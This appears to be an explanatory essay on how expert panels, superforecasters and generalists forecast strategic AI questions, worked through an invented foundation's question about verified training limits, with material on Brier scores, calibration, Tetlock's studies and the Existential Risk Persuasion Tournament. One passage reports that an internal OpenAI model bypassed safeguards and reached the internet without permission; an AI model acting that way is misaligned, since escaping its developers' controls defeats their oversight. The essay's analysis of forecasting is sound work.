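# Using expert panels to forecast strategic questions about AI

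## Strategic questions about AI and the people asked to forecast them

In forecasting, an expert panel is a group of people who put probabilities on future events and give their reasons. Economists have used such panels since at least the 1960s, when the Survey of Professional Forecasters began collecting expectations about inflation, growth and unemployment. Funders, governments and AI companies now ask panels how AI will develop, how states and firms will react, and which precautions will matter. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies of this kind. Karger argued for asking these questions because policymakers rely on forecasts about AI whether or not they write them down, and people who never state their probabilities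 find it hard to tell where they disagree.

### A question about limits on training

A strategic question about AI is one whose answer would change a plan and depends on how AI development, institutions and rivals interact. Suppose that in December 2026 a foundation asks a panel whether at least two leading AI developers will have accepted an externally verified limit on training new models by the end of 2028. The foundation, question and panellists are invented, but the news around them is real. If the panel gives a high probability, the foundation will pay for research on verification, so that inspectors have working methods when the limit takes effect. If the probability is low, it will spend the money on security inside individual companies.

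Technical progress matters to the question because it can both motivate a limit on AI and provide a way to check one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability, partly because of how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. Checking a limit is harder. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers measure their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and stop at an agreed value until safety monitoring catches up. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that no binding deal exists and that the proposal names no first threshold. The chief scientist concedes that laboratories compute perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, according to UA.News' Chinese-language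 *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A panellist who expects engineers to fix this by 2028 has reason to give a higher probability.

AI companies have conflicting incentives. OpenAI paused much of its training and evaluation in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company said the pause hurt its competitive position. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January and would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that outsiders cannot audit the delay because Anthropic's own documents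 are the only source for both it and the original date. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already questioned whether the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

By contrast, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose the company for that reason, and rivals copy the practice to compete for them. Both accounts could be right, because a company may well welcome a delay it controls and resist one that somebody else controls. Only the second kind of delay would count towards the foundation's question.

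Governments could require a slowdown in AI development or obstruct one. Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for federal law. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, one would let regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if the safeguards are inadequate. Without such a law, competitors who agree to slow down together might look like a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal. President Trump has been sceptical of a slower pace, though Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon.

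A panellist cannot estimate these parts separately and multiply the results, because they affect one another. Suppose three conditions each have a 50% chance: a workable method of verification, two willing companies, and a government that permits or requires the limit. If they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But a serious accident could make companies more willing, legislators more active and verification research better funded, all within a few months. If the three conditions nearly always occurred together, the joint chance would be close to 50%. Much of the work in a strategic forecast is therefore judging how likely the conditions are to occur together.

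Precedents are of little help here. Forecasters normally start from a base rate (how often similar events have happened before), and in this case the rate depends almost entirely on which events they count as similar. Amodei compares outside evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervision is based on established law, and the foundation's question is partly about whether comparable law will exist. The delays of autumn 2026 are also weak precedents because the companies imposed them on themselves.

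The foundation also can't confirm a no until the end of 2028, long after it has committed its money, though a yes could come sooner. It can't simply test its panellists on quicker questions and trust whoever does best. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger called it wishful thinking to expect two years of results to show who was right about AI's long-run effects, because short-run questions track very specific indicators. He was talking about outcomes decades away, and the problem is milder for a two-year question. But the foundation would still learn little about a panellist's grasp of competition law or boardroom politics from their success at predicting next quarter's benchmark scores.

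### Three kinds of panellist

A domain expert has professional knowledge of the field a question belongs to. Karger gave the argument for deferring to such people, which is that when a technology changes very fast, perhaps only those at its frontier understand what is coming. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that although experts have direct knowledge of technical progress, they necessarily have no track record in predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Their review, for the research organisation RAND, synthesises published work; language models largely drafted it and the researchers checked it.) The foundation faces a further difficulty because its question belongs to several fields. An engineer may know whether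 an inspector could detect a hidden training run, and a competition lawyer may know whether two rivals are allowed to sign the same agreement, but neither is an expert on the whole question.

Superforecasters are generalists who have scored well for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which the combined forecasts of skilled generalists matched or beat those of experts on well-specified questions, but they add that good results on short-term questions do not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. The foundation's question falls somewhere between the two because its deadline is fairly near but the event has hardly any precedent.

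The generalist strategic thinker, such as a former official or a historian of technology, is valued for reasoning across technology, politics and economics. If the answer to a question depends on how laboratories, investors and legislatures react to one another, a person who can follow those reactions may notice what specialists miss. Reputation and published work support the generalist's claim to this ability, but forecasting scores usually do not. Karger said that the organisers of the tournaments that established the accuracy of ordinary forecasters did not study the quality of the explanations, though policymakers find it hard to act on a number that comes without a mechanism. Those tournaments therefore did not measure the generalist's main strength. A generalist may give the foundation a fluent and very useful account of how rivals behave and still give a bad probability.

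One person can belong to more than one of these groups, and the correct answer may fall outside the range of their forecasts. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost about $35 million, while domain experts expected about $65 million. In September 2024, Karger expected both figures to prove too low, especially the superforecasters'.

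### Probabilities, resolution and scores

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage. Nobody can score the forecast until the question resolves, which requires a rule as well as a date. The foundation's wording leaves parts of that rule unclear. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts what the company does with a finished model, so it might not count as a limit on training even if an outside evaluator confirmed it. It is also unclear whether companies that obeyed a limit imposed by Congress in 2028 would have "accepted" it. Two panellists who agree completely about the future could give very different numbers because they interpret "accepted" differently.

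The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each question, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and square the result; then average over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ the probability stated for question i, and oᵢ its outcome. Lower is better. A panellist who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens. (Some tournaments add the squared gap for the event's not happening, which doubles every figure.)

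Because the errors are squared, forecasters score best on average when they report the probability they actually believe. If the evidence warrants 70% on each of a large set of questions, about seven in ten of the events will occur. A forecaster who says 70% each time will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than someone who says 50% every time.

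A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events she rates at 70% occur. Calibration is only part of accuracy. Suppose half of a set of events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A second forecaster gives half of the events an 80% chance and the rest 20%, and four in five of the first group happen and one in five of the second. She is just as well calibrated, but she scores 0.16 because she can tell which events are more likely.

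The foundation will not learn much about its panel from either measure after one question. A panellist who says 70% will get a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and luck could account for either. Scores are also nearly useless for very unlikely events. Karger gave the example of a set of events so rare that none of them happens. If one person gives each event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million, nobody ever learns who was right. Their Brier scores differ by only about 0.0001, but the difference between their forecasts is enormous for a funder weighing the risk of a catastrophe.

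### Three ways for a panellist to fall short

Three members of the invented panel each answer 40%. All three answers are flawed, but a reader can't tell how from the number alone.

An economist on the panel knows competition policy thoroughly but has never considered how anyone would verify a limit on AI training. Her forecast of 40% is a first impression, formed in the minute after she read the question. She lacks prior engagement, meaning work on the specific question before the foundation asked it. Her standing in a neighbouring subject makes this easy to overlook, perhaps for her as well. She needs time to work on the problem, and neither a news summary nor a course in probability would replace that.

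In the spring of 2026, the panel's former diplomat studied earlier inspection regimes, talked to people at the companies, and settled on a forecast of 40%. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The diplomat had stopped following the subject by then. His forecast is stale if he would change it on learning what has happened since he formed it. He might not change it by much. ABC News warned in the headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. But he has not had the chance to decide, and he may well still sound like the best-prepared member of the panel because he can explain his reasoning in detail.

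The last of the three once did well in forecasting tournaments. She has read everything up to last week and thought hard about the foundation's question, but she has not made a scored forecast in five years. She may understand the situation very well but be poor at turning that understanding into a probability, so that she says 40% where she would once have said 20% on the same evidence. More reading about AI would not help her, but practice with scored questions might.

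These failures can occur together, and fixing one may not fix the others. If an organiser sends all three panellists a briefing on the autumn's events, it will help the diplomat most, the economist a little and the former tournament forecaster hardly at all.

### How researchers gather expert judgement about AI

The main methods differ in how much they reveal about such failures. One-off surveys reach many people but question each of them only once, often without recording whether they had considered the question before. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. Repeated panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, question the same people several times, so organisers can see their views change.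 Tournaments add scoring or prizes, and sometimes organised debate. Online platforms such as Metaculus let large numbers of people forecast and revise when they like. The median Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria less demanding than many definitions of AGI. Small workshops and wargames involve fewer people but give them more time on one scenario. In exercises that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

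## Deciding which parts of a question a panel can answer

If the foundation asks its panel for a single probability, the answer will combine judgements about engineering, competition law, company finances and US politics. The panellists may have good grounds for some of these and almost none for others. Before inviting anybody, an organiser should therefore work out which parts of the question people can judge at all.

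### When practised judgement deserves trust

The best-known test comes from Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists who expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats intuition as recognition, in which something in a situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer. Recognition becomes a skill under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the cues a person sees are reliably linked to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback.

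An experienced nurse in neonatal intensive care meets both conditions. Infants with a dangerous infection often show subtle signs before their blood tests turn positive, and she has seen enough sick infants to recognise them. A stock trader doesn't meet the regularity condition, however long he practises, because the price already reflects any public information that could predict it. He may still feel as sure as the nurse. Kahneman and Klein warn that people cannot tell whether their own intuitions come from skill, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

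They add that professionals are usually expert in only some parts of their work. An auditor who is good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Intelligence analysts often get useful feedback on their short-term judgements, which can make them overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

An organiser can apply the two psychologists' test to each part of a strategic question, though neither was writing about AI. People who predict scores on published AI tests find out every few months whether they were right, but people who predict how rival laboratories will respond to a proposed limit have only a handful of past cases to learn from, and none involving an externally verified limit on training. Feedback may be poor even after a forecast's deadline. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, notes that many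 old long-range forecasts are too imprecise to score, and that even a precise forecast can't be checked if the necessary information is secret or unavailable. Information about whether a company complied with a private limit could easily be kept secret.

A forecast can also influence the outcome used to judge it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. The foundation could face a milder version of this problem. If it pays for verification research because the panel expects a limit, the research will make a limit easier to agree on, and the panel will seem better at forecasting than it was.

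The two conditions apply to intuitive answers. A panellist who spends several hours building an estimate from evidence may do well even in an irregular environment, but an organiser has little reason to give weight to a distinguished strategist's quick answer. Kahneman and Klein were more pessimistic than this about politics. They described long-term political forecasting as close to a "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They relied on a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which mostly scored forecasts of one to five years. Results over longer periods have since been more mixed.

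### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock had also asked small groups some longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). The questions were about things that change slowly but do sometimes change. In both years, forecasters gave the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the declaration with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

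Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The researchers classed four of the first group and eleven of the second as experts on nuclear proliferation because they had worked or written on it. They also classed nine of the second group as experts on borders. The others were highly educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country.

The researchers compared these people with two mechanical rules. One always predicts no change. The other always uses the rate at which events occurred over the period as its forecast, which gives it an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that rate in advance. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

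| Question and horizon | No change | Actual base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

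On nuclear weapons, the experts clearly beat both rules at 10 and 25 years. For countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers, the experts' 25-year forecasts averaged 72%, compared with 52% for the non-experts. On borders, the experts did no better than the non-experts, although both groups beat the base rate.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, discusses an explanation from one of them, the political scientist Daniel Treisman. He attributes the difference to "causal regularity". To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs the technical means and a government that thinks the weapon is worth the sanctions, and a specialist can check for both. Borders change for reasons that vary from one dispute to the next. Treisman expects expertise to help most with moderately regular processes, since anyone can predict very regular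 ones and nobody can predict very irregular ones.

The reply also measures how well forecasters separated events from non-events. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, so guessing gives 0.5. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the proliferation experts' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 and the non-experts' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

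The nuclear result is hard to square with the requirement for prompt feedback. The specialists' quick answers were good, even though only three countries on the list changed status between 1988 and 2022, too few for the specialists to have learned from repeated outcomes. They had probably learned the mechanism by studying it. If so, understanding a mechanism well can partly make up for scarce feedback, which is encouraging for some questions about AI.

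The study is small, though, and the researchers deliberately picked questions that forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well. They also had only one course of history to score the forecasts against. The proliferation experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the non-experts gave 13%. The experts scored better because nobody used one, but the same forecasts would have scored worse than the non-experts' if someone had.

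### Capability, reaction and consequence

An organiser can divide most strategic questions about AI into three parts: capability (what systems or methods will be able to do by a given date), reaction (what companies and governments will do about it) and consequence (how this will affect what the funder cares about). For the foundation, capability includes whether an inspector will be able to tell that a training run stayed within an agreed limit. Reaction covers whether two companies will accept such a limit and whether the government will let them. Consequence, the part that bears directly on the grant, covers how much worse a limit will work, if one exists in 2028, without the research the foundation could have funded.

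Capability looks most like the nuclear case, because some people understand the mechanism behind it. An engineer who has tried to detect hidden training runs can list the unsolved problems and say how long similar ones have taken. Reaction looks more like the border case, because a limit could come about through an accident, a statute, a bargain between two chief executives or pressure from investors, and each route depends on the peculiarities of the people involved. A competition lawyer or a generalist strategic thinker can help explain these routes, but the border forecasts give no reason to expect either to forecast more accurately than a well-informed outsider.

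People who have worked on inspection regimes can say most about the consequences of a limit, but their answers have to assume that one exists. If there is no limit in 2028, nobody will ever be able to score those answers.

Since the parts affect one another, asking about them in sequence works better than asking about them separately. An organiser might ask for the chance that a verification method works by the end of 2027, then for the chance that two companies accept a limit if the method works, and the chance that they accept one if it doesn't. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used a design of this kind on a much larger scale in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their final sample, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026, consisted of 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

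Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, it is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast economic growth, employment and inequality, both overall and assuming each scenario came true. They also read a reminder that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or slow adoption might delay its use.

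On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2045–2049 was 2.5% overall and 3.5% under rapid progress. The forecast under rapid progress was very uncertain, with the median economist's 10th and 90th percentiles at 1% and 7%.

Answers in this form let researchers find out what people disagree about. For example, two economists might both expect growth of 4% if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%, and they disagree only about the pace of AI. Another two might both put the chance of rapid progress at 20% and expect growth of 2% without it, but one expects 3% with it and the other 7%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.0%, and they disagree only about AI's effects. Real panellists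 differ in both ways at once. A variance decomposition estimates how much of the total spread in their forecasts comes from each source.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it. Disagreement about the pace of progress, which Cunningham argued in 2025 was the main source, mattered less. The result is weaker because only 121 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted ended up in the final sample. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so two economists who agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about AI in 2040 could appear to disagree about its effects.

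This measurement still comes from AI questions, unlike the nuclear forecasts and the studies of nurses. It suggests that a panel made up entirely of capabilities forecasters could miss much of the disagreement that matters. But it concerns growth, and the foundation's question concerns an agreement between rivals, so the foundation should check whether the same holds there. A simple check is to ask each panellist for the probability of a verified limit, first assuming slow AI progress and then assuming rapid progress. If the two answers are nearly the same, the panel doesn't need to spend an afternoon discussing the pace of AI.

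### Finding a nearer sign

When a panel has no good grounds for answering part of a question, and the outcome will come too late to help, the organiser can look for an earlier event that would change the answer. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests a way of finding such events. A conditional tree starts from a large question and branches at events that would make the outcome more or less likely.

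Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change this probability. The institute's staff turned these suggestions into 75 questions with precise resolution rules. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist.

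They were rating value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to one question to change her belief about another. It depends on how likely each answer is, so a question about a shocking event will score low if almost nobody expects the event to happen. McCaslin and colleagues expressed it as a percentage of the maximum, meaning the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that she would expect the answer to remove.

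For comparison, they took ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 40 tries). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

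These ratios compare small numbers. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove about 6.3% of the uncertainty, and the best platform question about 0.3%. All eight raters thought extinction very unlikely, at 0.25% on average, whereas the concerned experts in a separate survey averaged about 17%. Some of the high averages were also high largely because of a single rater. No one has shown that superforecasters' short-run accuracy carries over to long-run risks. The ratings are also predictions about how the raters would change their own minds, and the researchers suggest checking these predictions as questions begin to resolve in 2030.

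The full procedure takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend a shorter version with one or two questions per interview. The foundation can get much of the benefit from a small calculation. Suppose its staff put the chance of a verified limit by the end of 2028 at 10%. An early sign would be an outside body publishing, by the end of June 2027, the results of checking one developer's training run against a limit agreed in advance. The staff give this a 20% chance, and if it happens they would raise their estimate to 30%.

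These three numbers determine what they should believe if the sign does not appear. The two possible answers, weighted by their chances, must average out to the 10% they started with:

0.10 = 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × x, so x = 0.05

The staff should therefore drop to 5% if June 2027 passes without a published check. The expected shift is the average size of the change:

0.20 × (30 − 10) + 0.80 × (10 − 5) = 4 + 4 = 8 percentage points

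The same arithmetic shows when a panellist's answers are inconsistent. A panellist who starts at 10% and gives the sign a 20% chance of appearing can't consistently forecast 30% if it appears and 10% if it doesn't, because the weighted average of those forecasts is 14%.

A sign that would move the estimate more may be much less useful if it is unlikely to appear. Suppose a treaty on training limits would raise the estimate from 10% to 90% but has only a 1% chance of being signed by June 2027. Without the treaty, the estimate would fall to about 9.2%. The expected shift is about 1.6 percentage points, a fifth of the shift expected from the published check.

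To compare the published check with the percentages from the extinction study, the foundation needs a different scale. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At 10% the entropy is 0.325. Once the foundation knows whether the sign has appeared, the expected entropy is 0.20 × 0.611 + 0.80 × 0.199, or about 0.281. Learning this would therefore remove about 14% of the uncertainty on average. That is more than twice the figure for the best question about extinction, but the foundation's numbers are invented and its deadline is much closer.

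A shift in belief is useful to the foundation only if it could change the grant. Suppose the staff would fund verification research if they put the chance of a limit above 20%. The sign would then matter, because their estimate would move to either 30% or 5%. If their threshold were 50%, the expected shift would still be 8 percentage points, but they would make the same decision either way. The sign also has to come early enough. A check published in June 2027 leaves 18 months for research before the deadline, and one published in November 2028 leaves almost none.

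### Choosing a panel, a sign or a trend

For each part of the question, the organiser can now ask the panel directly, ask it about an earlier sign of the outcome, or use a base rate or trend instead.

A base rate or trend is the natural choice when there are many similar cases and a clear measure of the outcome. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared simple formulas with professional judgement. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from their consistency, whereas people give different answers to the same case on different days. But a formula fails when conditions change, as they often do in AI. When researchers regularly publish a measure of AI capability, the organiser can start from the trend and ask the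 panel what might break it.

Asking the panel directly makes sense when the outcome depends on a mechanism that some panellists understand. One example is whether laboratories can make their perplexity scores comparable by 2028, since engineers can explain what the laboratories would have to standardise.

For the decisions of boards and legislators, the foundation has neither a series of similar cases nor a well-understood mechanism, so it should ask about the published check in June 2027. It can still ask for a probability for the end of 2028, since even the border forecasters did better than the base rate, but it should treat the answer as weak evidence. If the grant can be split, the foundation could pay for a small verification project now and decide on the rest in July 2027, when it will know whether anyone has published a check.

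## Choosing between generalists, superforecasters and domain experts

Once the foundation has decided which parts of its question to put to people, it must choose whom to ask. It could invite engineers and competition lawyers, superforecasters, or generalist strategic thinkers like its former diplomat. No study seems to compare all three on strategic questions about AI. The closest studies compare specialists with outsiders on politics, and domain experts with superforecasters on a handful of questions about AI.

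### Specialists and well-read outsiders

Kahneman and Klein based their pessimism about political forecasting on Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and forecasters gave each a probability. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three outcomes equal probability, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends.

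Tetlock also had specialists forecast outside their own field, for example by answering questions about a different region. They did roughly as well as the specialists in that field. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did worse than both groups. Knowledge therefore improved forecasts, but only up to about the level of a person who follows the news closely.

Style of thinking made more difference. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs" for people who explain events through one big idea and "foxes" for people who draw on many ideas and qualify all of them. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs, who did worst on long-range questions about their own specialty, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their big idea. The experts whom journalists quoted most often were, if anything, less accurate than the rest.

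These results favour generalists over specialists, but only generalists with the right habits of thought. A strategist who attributes every development in AI to rivalry between the United States and China is a hedgehog, even if she discusses many fields. An organiser can get some idea of a candidate's thinking style by asking what would count against their main view and when they last changed their mind about something important. Tetlock's result is an average over many political questions, so specialists can still forecast better where they understand the mechanism, as they later did on nuclear proliferation.

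### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

Superforecasters became known through a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers online and put the most accurate 2% in teams. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) repeats the usual account, in which the volunteers won easily and beat the agencies' own analysts. In many versions they beat the analysts by 30%, although only the analysts could read secret reports.

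The 30% figure comes from results leaked to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius, who published them. The agencies never denied them, but much of the underlying data remains classified, so outsiders cannot check the calculation.

A later review of the evidence questioned whether the 30% figure measures a difference between the forecasters. The analysts traded in an internal prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's forecast. Tetlock and Mellers instead collected probabilities and combined them with a formula. This method tends to be more accurate than a market with few traders, and few people can trade in a classified market. Some of the 30% may therefore come from the formula rather than the forecasters' skill.

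The analysts may not have been forecasting within their expertise either. Analysts specialise, but the market covered a wide range of topics, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the rouble. They also had little reason to try hard. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger drew on research into why the agencies never took up crowd forecasting, and explained that a bad forecast could embarrass an analyst while a good one might be forgotten. Access to secret reports may even have made the analysts' forecasts somewhat less accurate, since experiments show that people give information more weight when they believe it is secret.

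The contest still shows that well-chosen amateurs can forecast short-run questions about world politics very well. But the foundation can't conclude from it that superforecasters would beat a competition lawyer on competition law, because nobody tested that.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, compared superforecasters and experts more directly. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. (The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* swaps the two numbers, apparently by mistake.) The experts studied AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

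The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged the superforecaster teams with expert teams for another round of debate and revision. Finally, each merged team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everybody answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words in total.

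The organisers rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy, giving cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most helpful. Participants could not be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers also tried bonuses for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

Clancy (2023), *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, which uses the tournament's forecasts, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. In a reader comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another reader comment there gives the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and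 51% for experts.

The people who stayed may not be typical of either group. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger recalled in his interview that three superforecasters had refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He also suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. The tournament's "AI experts" were also not necessarily people who build advanced models. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

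The groups' final forecasts differed widely on the largest risks. The table gives median probabilities for events by 2100. For AI and nuclear war, "experts" means people who study that particular risk.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 2% | 12% |
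| Human extinction because of AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction because of nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Human extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

In the last row, the two groups agreed about the risk from asteroids, where both could look up how often large ones hit the Earth. If the experts were gloomy about everything, or bad with small numbers, they would have given a higher figure there too.

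They were also fairly close on how fast AI would advance. Superforecasters expected advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, in 2060, and the experts expected it in 2046. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Like the economists in the later growth survey, the two groups disagreed more about the effects of powerful AI than about when it would arrive. The foundation's choice between them may therefore matter more for forecasts of AI's effects than for forecasts of its capabilities.

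Over four months of argument, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially moved the other. Karger thought the experts might have been reacting to the news rather than to the superforecasters. A possible explanation for the lack of persuasion is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, rather than weighing evidence methodically, once they no longer risk being proved wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

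Some participants blamed the lack of agreement on the format, citing hasty notes, slow comment threads and anonymous teammates. The format can't be the whole explanation, because worried and sceptical forecasters also reached little agreement in a later collaboration that gave them much more time to argue. An organiser who puts both groups on a panel can expect to learn why they disagree, but can't count on a consensus.

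### What the scores showed in 2025

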